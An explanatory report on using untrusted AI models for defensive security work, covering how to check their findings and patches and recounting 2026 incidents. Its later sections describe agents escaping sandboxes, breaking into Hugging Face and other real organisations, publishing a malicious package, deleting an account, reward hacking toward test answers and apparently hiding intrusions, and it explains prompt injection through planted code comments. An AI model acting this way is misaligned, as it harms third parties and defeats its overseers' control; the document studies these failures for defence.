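# Using capable but untrusted AI models for cybersecurity work, and limiting what they know

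## What is the problem with giving security work to a capable AI that is not trusted?

Cybersecurity is the protection of computer systems against misuse. Much of the work is finding flaws in software and repairing them before attackers can exploit them. Large language models are AI models that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code. By 2026 they could do much of this security work about as well as skilled professionals. But the abilities that help a model repair software also help it break into systems, and the people using it cannot be sure that its repairs are correct, that it will keep to its assignment, or that it will not end up serving an attacker.

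A hospital might want a model to search its patient-records software for flaws and write the fixes. Something close to this happened in the first quarter of 2026. AISLE, a company that sells AI-based code analysis, ran its analyser on OpenEMR, an open-source health-record system (anyone may read and change its code) that more than 100,000 medical providers use, by the company's count. The analyser found 38 flaws and proposed a fix for each. OpenEMR's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, reviewed the findings, adapted some of the fixes and released most of them about four weeks after the first report. This is the vendor's own account, and it loosely compares the result with that of a human team that disclosed 23 flaws in 2018, though the code had years to change in between. The flaws are real, however. Each has a number in the public catalogue of software flaws, and in a press release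 from AISLE (2026) the director of the OpenEMR Foundation, Brady Miller, confirms that the tool found dozens.

Before agreeing to this, the hospital would have to believe that a proposed fix closes the flaw and leaves everything else working. This matters more on a ward than in most offices, because ill patients depend on the systems around the clock and repairs can take a system offline for a time, as TechTarget's *Georgia Tech builds network sandbox to test hospital cyber defenses* explains. The hospital would also have to believe that the model will touch only the systems it was pointed at, that nothing it reads while working can redirect it, and that nobody else will get the list of flaws, which an attacker could use to break in. A hospital that hires a human tester has the same worries, but it can rely on references, a contract and the tester's fear of prosecution. With a model, it has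 little beyond the developer's test results and its own trials.

### The basic terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. One of the OpenEMR vulnerabilities caused a request limited to a single patient to return data about everybody. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers can use before a patch exists, so called because the software's maker has had zero days to prepare. A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a system to learn whether an attacker could. It goes further than reading code because the tester has to confirm in a controlled setting that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, uses this distinction when deciding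 which customers need its more permissive systems.

A case from November 2026 shows most of these at once. Quang Luong, a researcher at the security firm Calif, used AI to find a vulnerability in Java, a programming language used in much banking, hospital and government software. According to Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*, Calif said that finding the flaw took one hour, producing the first working exploit took two more, and the model cost under $200. Other firms confirmed the flaw, but the times and cost are Calif's own figures, and Calif added that no single exploit works everywhere. Oracle, which owns Java, issued a patch. On 17 November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged everyone to install it. Two days later, Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, reported that attackers were already trying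 to exploit the flaw, with no confirmed success. Hospital technology departments were racing to "patch before they hack", as an American Hospital Association adviser put it in Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026).

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that store its lasting knowledge. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and after each round an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right prediction a little more likely. If the text includes security manuals and published exploits, the ability to produce such things ends up in the weights too. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. OpenAI used it in April 2026 to make GPT‑5.4‑Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era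 of cyber defense* (2026), this model refuses fewer security requests than the ordinary model and can analyse finished programs without their source code.

*Context* is the text that a model receives or fetches while it works. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so a model loses anything it picked up from context once that text is removed. *Tools* are programs that the model can operate. For example, CodeMender, a Google DeepMind system (2025) that repairs vulnerabilities, uses a debugger (a program for watching other software run step by step) and a source-code browser. An *agent* usually means a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. In the hospital example, the hospital's code would be in the context, and general knowledge of how such code tends to fail would be in the weights.

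### What "roughly human-level" and "untrusted" mean

"Roughly human-level" here means that a model can do tasks that take a skilled professional hours or days, though it may not work the way a person does. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, as TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* reports. The match is only rough because a model's abilities are uneven. It may finish in one hour what would take a person a week and then fail at something that looks no harder.

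An untrusted model is one whose users lack sufficient evidence that it will do only what they intend, though it may be perfectly reliable. In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) quotes Sean Kelly, a physician and an executive at the security company Imprivata, who wants hospitals to give each agent credentials for one task and a limited time. Kelly calls this "almost a case of guilty until proven innocent". The policy suits an untrusted model, though "guilty" is a little strong for a system the hospital does not know enough about.

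Testing can supply some of the missing evidence. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. One of the company's tests placed a vulnerable service within the model's reach but outside its assignment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the model left that service alone in 99.93% of runs without special safety instructions and in all runs with them. This was a large improvement on the previous version, which did so in 94.49% of runs, according to ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber*.

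This result is still not enough for the hospital to fully trust the model. The remaining 0.07% is seven runs in ten thousand, which is a small risk for one hospital but a larger one across a product with thousands of users. OpenAI ran the test on its own model and covered only one kind of temptation. A harder problem is that a model may notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. Fouad Matin, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on cybersecurity, conceded at the launch that this remains a concern. Trust is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the job. The same evidence might justify letting a model read code on an isolated machine but not letting it install changes on the system that a ward is using.

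### Four reasons for distrust

The simplest problem is that the AI can make honest mistakes. Dark Reading reported in 2024 that when Google researchers had AI write fixes for bugs, a large portion of the fixes were invalid because the patched software no longer ran or still had the bug. Automatic checks caught those. A patch that runs and removes the flaw but subtly changes what the software does is more troublesome. If it altered how a records system matches patients to their allergies, for example, it could do more harm than the flaw it removed. Such patches are one reason human researchers at Google review every CodeMender patch before it goes to an outside project, as SecurityBrief UK describes.

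A separate problem is misuse by the person giving the orders, in which the model may work exactly as instructed. In May 2026, Google's threat analysts disclosed that criminals had used an AI model to find and weaponize a zero-day in a popular open-source administration tool. The flaw let them bypass two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity required at login), according to Medcrypt's *What an AI-Discovered Zero-Day Means for Medical Device Security* (2026). Anthropic has also reported an attack campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to National Law Review's *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026). Such misuse can harm a hospital that has never used an AI model itself.

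Someone other than the user can also take control of a model. Language models receive both instructions and data as text, and they do not reliably keep the two apart. An attacker can therefore plant text in a document that the model treats as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. Experts in Bettelheim's article warn that an outsider could use this technique to take over a physician's AI agent and have it look up sensitive information and move across clinical systems. Security work is especially vulnerable because much of the text the model reads comes from strangers, and some of it from attackers. For example, the hospital's software might include a component from an outside supplier, with a comment telling any AI reviewer to skip the file or send its findings to a certain address. The model could then leak the hospital's list of flaws, even though the hospital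 asked for nothing improper.

Finally, the model may pursue its task, or aims of its own, beyond what its users allowed. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia got into non-public parts of a government network that held information on the country's universal health programme, though nobody had asked it to break in. It also appeared to try to hide what it had done. Bettelheim takes this account from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Such an agent could be described as over-zealous about its task or as having an aim of its own. The distinction is partly a question of wording, but it matters in practice because a shortcut on one task might never recur, while a settled aim would carry over to other tasks and could lead the agent to act harmless in tests.

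### The dilemma

The knowledge that makes a model useful to a defender is largely what makes it dangerous. To find a flaw in the hospital's records system, the model has to recognise the kinds of mistake that attackers look for. To show that the flaw deserves attention this week, it often has to demonstrate an attack. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that defenders also need exploitation to prove that a vulnerability matters, although people think of it as something only attackers do. In the Java case, the same researcher found the flaw and had a working exploit three hours later.

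The wording of a request also reveals little about the intent behind it. "Find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), could come from a hospital that wants to patch its software or from a thief who has copied it. A developer that blocks such requests blocks both. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards for a later model could "also block legitimate defensive work", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

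Security professionals faced this problem long before language models. Cobalt Strike, a program that simulates intrusions so that defenders can practise, dates from 2012, and attackers have used it against hospitals and others ever since. According to TechTarget's account of a warning from Health-ISAC, the health sector's threat-sharing body, the first meaningful progress against that abuse came in 2023. A capable model makes the problem worse because it can give attackers skill as well as software.

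Some defensive tasks, such as writing a clean patch or checking who may open which record, take less knowledge of attacks than a penetration test does. OpenAI says that its ordinary GPT‑5.5, with vetted access, handles the vast majority of legitimate defensive work, including code review and patch validation, and that only work such as penetration testing calls for the more permissive version. This suggests that much defensive work does not require a model to carry out attacks on request. It does not show that a model could do this work without knowing about attacks, since GPT‑5.5 may use that knowledge whenever it reviews a file. How much defensive work a model could do without it is the central uncertainty in the rest of this report.

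Refusing to use the models is also risky. In October 2026, Google said that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). An attacker's model may find such a flaw too. Robert Eardley, the technology chief of University Hospitals in Cleveland, expects that hospitals may have to change their code nightly to keep up, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*.

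### Three responses

Users can check the model's results, developers can limit who uses the model, and developers can limit what it knows.

Checking an AI's patches works best for catching honest errors. Engineers can run the patched software, have a colleague read the change, or try it first on a copy of the network. Georgia Tech researchers are building an imitation hospital network for this purpose with three Georgia hospital systems. But people are slow, and someone has to read every finding. OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings to the maintainers of Linux, the operating system most servers run on, when it released GPT‑6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Checking patches also does nothing to stop criminals who have their own models, because they don't submit patches for review.

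Limiting who can use a model is meant to stop that criminal. OpenAI verifies the identity of people who want its security models and reserves the most capable ones for approved customers. But a vetted hospital can still receive a bad patch, and hostile text can still hijack the model it uses.

Limiting what a model knows addresses a weakness in the usual safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are separate systems that block inputs or outputs they flag as dangerous. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that neither measure changes what the weights contain, so a determined attacker who gets past them can still use the knowledge. A model that never had the knowledge, or has really lost it, is less useful to anyone who takes control of it and less able to break into things during its own task. Misuse, hijacking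 and overreach would all become less dangerous, but honest error would not. It might well become more common, because a model that knows little about attacks may miss flaws or write patches that an attacker can get around. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Skill at finding flaws in code is an obvious candidate because it grows out of skill at reading code.

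## How well do current models do defensive security work, and how can their results be checked?

Models are best at finding flaws, and the evidence is also strongest for that ability. There is less evidence about their patches, and very little that a hospital could use to predict how well a model will read its logs or analyse malware (software written to do harm). The evidence is uneven partly because a claimed flaw is the easiest of these results to check.

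### Finding flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished in August 2025, is a useful baseline. Seven teams built systems that combined language models with older analysis tools. The systems worked without human help on copies of real open-source programs to which the organisers had added flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted, they could count how many of those the systems missed. No complete list of flaws exists for ordinary software, and most of the figures since then count only what models found.

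Some of the finalists went on to look for bugs in live software. FuzzingBrain, a system from one of the teams, found 62 new flaws in 26 open-source projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. It relies on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs until one makes it crash, so it mainly finds errors in handling memory or checking input. Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second in the contest, keeps a public tally of a larger effort, *Issues found*. It lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, with 466 fixes merged and 213 awaiting a decision. The total includes unconfirmed bugs and reports that somebody closed after a first look.

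Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted about 1,500 serious security flaws published by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. The rise began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and opened it to selected companies and researchers through Project Glasswing. The timing suggests that AI contributed, but we can't tell from the count who or what found each flaw.

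Glasswing has produced many more findings than fixes. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported that, at an early count, more than 1,500 critical flaws had proved genuine and almost 100 had patches, and that Anthropic expected the confirmed total to reach as many as 3,900. By late July the programme had more than 23,000 findings of all kinds. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported that VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, could match them to only 126 published CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of flaws) and one confirmed case of exploitation. Some of that gap is due to delay, because finders normally keep a flaw secret while its maintainers work on a fix. The 126 CVEs therefore don't give a success rate for the 23,000 findings, some of which may also turn out not to be genuine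 flaws.

European agencies have published some of the most encouraging results. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, reviewed 27 software projects using models from OpenAI and others. According to OpenAI, maintainers assessed 88 of the potential issues and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84. In other work, ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. The worst was in a program for tracking vulnerabilities. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* explains that the program accepted account-recovery links that had already been used, so an attacker with an old link could reset the password and take over the account. Fuzzing alone would be unlikely to catch this flaw because it is an error in the program's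 logic and causes no crash.

CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, found six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. Two of them together let an attacker take over a router without a password. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* (2026) credits the discoveries to two OpenAI models, GPT‑5.5‑cyber and GPT‑5.6‑sol, but CERT Polska's *MikroTrick* (2026) gives a more complicated account of one of the two critical flaws. After MikroTik released its patches on 3 September, the team compared the old and new versions to see whether its reported flaws were gone. It noticed that the new version also refused usernames beginning with a hyphen or a space, a change it had not asked for. Router owners had meanwhile posted logs of apparent attacks online. From the change and the logs, the team worked out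 the flaw within an hour and wrote a working demonstration. So attackers had this flaw before CERT Polska did, and MikroTik had already fixed it.

The MikroTrick case is still good evidence that models speed up expert work. Paganini (2026), in *AI Helps Uncover MikroTrick Attack Chain in MikroTik RouterOS*, reports that uncovering the whole attack took days. But the team and the models found the six flaws together, with researchers directing the models and testing their suggestions on real routers, so a hospital without such a team shouldn't expect the same results.

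### Why the success rates disagree

The 95% from the EU review looks very different from the results at OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on. Of a little over 400 reports in twelve months, 43, or roughly one in ten, led to a published CVE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. The project received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025, and now receives as many as 70.

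These figures can both be right because they measure different things. Security agencies ran the EU review, and the maintainers judged whether each issue was genuine. OpenSSL's figure covers all reports from strangers, whether or not AI wrote them, and measures how many led to a public security notice. A real bug that no attacker could use might therefore count as a success in the EU review but not at OpenSSL. The EU figure also leaves out any findings that the agencies discarded before maintainers saw them, and OpenAI, which sells some of the models, does not say how many there were. Even if the 88 issues were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to 98 percent.

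GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, ran a pilot with its owner Microsoft in which checking reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). A success rate for those 99 reports would describe the models and the checking together. A hospital that ran the same models without the checking would have to deal with thousands of raw findings.

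Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. His project used to pay for reports of security flaws, and worthless AI-written reports overwhelmed it until he ended the payments in February 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes how the junk has largely stopped since then and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities has passed its 2024 level. It is hard to know how much of this is due to better models, since they improved at about the same time as the payments ended.

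In his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) described the better reports as "Polished, professional, often wrong about security". In his experience, models are good at finding bugs but weak at judging whether a bug matters to an attacker. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the good ones take longer. They also rarely come with a fix.

Claims that nobody reviews can spread widely. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that JFrog, a software security company, examined 55 CVEs from a single code repository and concluded that AI had invented 54 of them. They had nonetheless reached the US government's official vulnerability database. A coding agent that consults the database might waste time repairing flaws that do not exist, and perhaps damage working software.

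The usual remedy is to require whoever reports a flaw to supply a way to check it. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from a foundation that supports open-source infrastructure, calls for a tested demonstration of the flaw and a tested fix. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from a related security foundation, calls for the same and warns about invented findings and inflated severity scores. This moves work from the maintainer to the person using the model, who can often have the model do it. The remedy works well for only some kinds of claim.

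### Confirming, patching, logs and malware

Confirming a flaw takes much the same skill as attacking. The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack, which Claude Mythos Preview completed, is a demanding test of that skill because each added step is another chance to fail. Without retries, a model that got each step right 95% of the time would complete all 32 only about 19% of the time, and at 99% it would succeed about 72% of the time. In practice a model can retry, so finishing the chain also suggests that it can notice a failed step and try something else.

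A Council of the EU document summarises the institute's wider finding that the length of cyber tasks models can handle alone has been doubling over months rather than years, perhaps faster recently. For defenders, this is good evidence that a model could carry out a penetration test. It is weaker evidence that a model could repair a flaw, because a patch has to close every route through the flaw, while an attacker needs only one. A simulated network may also lack the staff and alarms that would interrupt a real intruder.

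The best numbers for patches are the contest's 43 and Trail of Bits' 466 merged fixes. A merged fix was accepted by a maintainer who knows the code, which is meaningful evidence but doesn't prove that the fix is complete. At curl, writing a fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the flaw, so a model that writes patches saves less time there than one might expect. ENISA anticipates that checking AI-written patches may become another bottleneck, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). In an ENISA survey, 45% of the companies that manage computer systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

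That delay is dangerous because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Using MikroTik's patch and the posted logs, CERT Polska built a working attack in about an hour, and anyone with similar skill could have done the same. On 5 September, scans still found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices whose remote-login service was open to the internet, though the scans did not test how many were vulnerable.

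The MikroTik logs also show why log entries need to be read together. One line recorded a failed login by a user called "-2", which on its own looks like a typing mistake. Another recorded the creation of an account called "ops", a routine task for administrators. But both happened in the same session, and somebody who has failed to log in should not be able to create an account. A model can look for such contradictions across far more text than a person can read. ENISA and CERT-EU have used advanced models since July to monitor EU institutions continuously, according to Clubic, and NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a month with OpenAI's models. This shows that defenders find the models worth using, but not how many attacks the models miss.

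In August 2025 Microsoft described Project Ire, a prototype that takes apart an unknown program and decides whether it is malicious. Microsoft tested it on nearly 4,000 files that the company's other automatic systems had been unable to classify. About nine in ten of the files it flagged were malicious, but it caught only about a quarter of the malicious files. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are probably out of date. Defenders still need both kinds of figure, because an analyst who checked only the flagged files would not see how many malicious ones the prototype had missed.

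### One missing length check

Suppose the hospital's records system receives messages from clinics. Each message begins with a number, *n*, the length of a patient's name, followed by the name itself. The program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the name (a byte holds roughly one letter). It then copies *n* bytes into that space without checking that *n* is at most 64.

To check a model's report of the flaw, an engineer sends a message in which *n* is 200. The program writes 136 bytes past the end of the space, and a memory-checking tool stops it and reports the faulty line. Anyone can repeat this test, so it matters much less whether the model is trustworthy. The engineer should use an unmodified copy of the program, and should either write the test message independently or run the model's version on an isolated machine, because a demonstration from an untrusted model is itself untrusted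 code. In one fake report that Stenberg analyzes, the function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the debugging record was made up. Trying to reproduce the crash would have exposed this.

Reproducing a flaw doesn't show how severe it is. If only one locked-down machine can send the messages that trigger it, the flaw may not be urgent. Failing to reproduce a flaw doesn't prove that it isn't there, because the engineer may have missed the necessary conditions. OpenSSL's maintainers find that showing a bug cannot be exploited is often harder than showing that it can.

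Now the model writes a patch that rejects any message in which *n* is greater than 64. The message with 200 no longer does harm, ordinary names still work, and every existing test passes. But if the program stores *n* as a number that can be negative, an attacker can send −1, which passes the check because it is not greater than 64. A copying routine that handles only positive numbers may then read the same bits as 4,294,967,295. An attacker could also state a length of 60 and send only five letters. The program would also copy the next 55 bytes in memory, possibly from another patient's record, and might send them back. Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw disclosed in 2014, worked in much the same way.

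The patch could also create a new problem. If the model had cut long names off at 64 bytes instead of rejecting them, two patients whose names share their first 64 bytes might end up with the same entry. Memory tools would not detect this, because cutting the names short would not cause a memory error.

RouterOS had a similar, real flaw. Its service for testing connection speed did check sizes, but the arithmetic in the check could go below zero. For example, subtracting an 8-byte header from a 5-byte packet should give −3, but a program that allows only positive 32-bit numbers gets 4,294,967,293. In RouterOS, this error combined with two others could crash the router or expose its memory. A reviewer who looked only for missing length checks could have missed this flaw, because the check was there.

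Finally, the hospital asks the model to read the whole program, and the model reports that no length check is missing. The hospital can't test this claim by sending a message and reproducing a crash. It would receive the same report whether the model was correct, overlooked a flaw, or saw one and left it out.

The hospital can at best estimate how often the model misses flaws, for example by planting some, as DARPA did. Suppose that 200 of the program's 1,000 files lack a check, and that the model catches 80% of these with no false alarms. It flags 160 files and passes 840, of which 40 are flawed. About one clean report in 21 is therefore wrong, and the hospital can't tell which ones. The 80% is also uncertain, because planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. A model might also detect which flaws were planted and report those while withholding others.

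A second model can help estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. If one model finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common, then the second found half of the first model's 20. If it also found about half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total, and about five are still undiscovered. This calculation assumes that the models' misses are unrelated, but models trained on much the same text may well miss the same flaws. In that case their lists overlap more, and the estimate is too low. Stenberg already sees duplicate reports from different people running the same tools.

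A report that finds no flaws is more useful if the hospital also asks the model to show what it checked. For example, the model could list every place where the program copies data and give the line of code that limits the length of each copy. An engineer can then check those lines, and a simple search program can look for copying operations missing from the list. This lets people verify some of the model's claim that the program has no flaws, but only for the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to ask about.

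A list of flaws found can also make the rest of the code seem safer than it is. Within a month of the MikroTik disclosures, an anonymous researcher reported another critical RouterOS flaw, again a size calculation that fell below zero, this time in the router's web interface. Cybernews' *MikroTik's RouterOS has a near maximum severity bug* lists versions earlier than 7.24 as affected. CERT Polska did not necessarily miss the flaw, since it may have been absent from the version the team studied. But MikroTik's September fixes included version 7.23.4 for users still on an older branch, and going by those version numbers, anyone who installed it would still have had the web flaw.

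### What tests, review and proof establish

A test shows how a program behaved only on the inputs that were tried. A computer could try every 32-bit value of *n*, since there are only about 4.3 billion, but a message with 20 free bytes has more than 10^48 possible contents, too many to test. Fuzzing tries more of them than hand-written tests do, but still only a sample. CERT Polska's check of MikroTik's patches had a similar limit. The team confirmed that the patches stopped the attacks it had observed, which was the urgent question at the time, but this didn't show whether they would stop other attacks on the same code.

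An independent reviewer can ask questions that no one wrote a test for, such as whether the program should accept messages from an unknown clinic. A reviewer who knows the software may also spot another routine with the same mistake. But reviewers get tired, and expert time is scarce. A second AI model is cheaper, but it may miss the same problems as the first, and the same planted text in the code could mislead both. Review is therefore most useful when the reviewer differs from the author, which is a reason to keep some people involved in reviewing AI-written patches.

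Formal proof can go further. It is a mathematical argument, which a computer checks step by step, that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. For the records system, the specification might be that the program copies a name only if

0 ≤ *n* ≤ 64 and *n* ≤ *m*,

where *m* is the number of bytes that actually arrived after the length. The first condition rules out both 200 and −1, and the second rules out the name that is shorter than its stated length. An untrusted model can even write the proof, because the hospital has to trust only the proof checker and its own reading of the specification. This is about as close as one can get to a clean report that can be verified.

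The hard part is writing the specification. The proof above does not rule out cutting names off at 64 bytes, because the specification does not forbid it. A proof could have caught ENISA's reusable recovery link only if someone had first specified that each link works only once. Writing the right condition takes some idea of how an attacker might abuse the program, so using proofs still requires security knowledge.

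A proof about one part of a system can also depend on other parts working correctly. In RouterOS, the program that opens an administrator's session doesn't check the password again, because the remote-login server is supposed to have done so already. But an attacker could ask the server to renew its encryption keys during login, and the server would then continue as if the login had succeeded. Even a valid proof about the session program would not have held for the real router if it assumed that only logged-in users could reach the program.

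## What has gone wrong when capable models were given security tasks?

An engineer can check a model's patch before installing it, but by then it is too late to prevent any harm the model did to other people's computers while working. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models had attacked real systems, without being asked to, during tests of their hacking ability. In every case, the testers had switched off some of the public versions' safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

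### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have had no route to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they got online by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in a shared service that supplied them with software. They then found login credentials online that belonged to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, and downloaded four private collections of code. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT‑5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both were running without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get.

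The agents were looking for the answers to the test. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the shared service. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models that keep working for a very long time, and messages between agents that drew them away from their assignments. It also found that cheating had become more common during the research model's training because some of the cheats had earned a reward. Isolating the test better would have prevented this break-in, but the model would still have learned to cheat.

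There were earlier signs of trouble. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the shared service since May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to the same test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber tests two days later. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published a 91-page analysis, but it doesn't cover the weeks in which most of the warnings appeared because OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's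 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that American models' safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Its investigators had faced the full safeguards, although the attacking agents had been running with reduced ones.

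### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for models that had got online when they should not have. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts (full records of a model's reasoning and actions) that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts automatically, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, which is useful because Anthropic was in effect relying on Claude to check its own behaviour.

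All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the public versions.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target and then came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four runs, gained access to several hundred rows of data, and in the most aggressive run deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python users install software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes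 that all fifteen belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware, but one of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.

The other two models had lost their targets. An unreleased research model's target machine shut down on schedule in the middle of the exercise. The model searched for it, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it recognised the company as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it took control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

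Giving the models a way to quit might have prevented some of this. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, every time. A hospital could easily give its own agents the same option.

The first three break-ins also took little skill. In July Anthropic said the models had relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and had not found or exploited any complex vulnerabilities. But OpenAI's agents discovered new flaws. Removing only advanced hacking knowledge might therefore have hindered OpenAI's agents, but would probably not have protected the companies that Claude attacked.

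### How ignorance contributed

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models had been given false information about where they were. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. One reason was that it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the identity of the websites it visited, although they were genuine. Another was that the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. A model's training data ends at some date, so it can mistake the real current date for an invented one.

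In September Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now thinks that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about the harm it might do. Both problems appeared in less severe form in the other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely.

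The company tested how much the false belief mattered by replaying the run from just before Mythos 5 settled on its plan, with extra signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the extra signs. Only a line explicitly stating that the machine was live on the public internet made a clear difference. With that line, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

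Opus 4.7 did recognise that the company was real, but wrongly assumed that it had agreed to take part. Adding a record that showed an established business made almost no difference, and the model still engaged with the company's site in about two thirds of replays. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was only reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

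So a false belief explains only part of the harm. Hacking skill made the break-ins possible, and clear information about the real situation would probably have prevented several of them. Limiting what a model knows about attacks can make it safer by reducing the damage it can do, but it has less reason to stop if it also knows less about its own situation.

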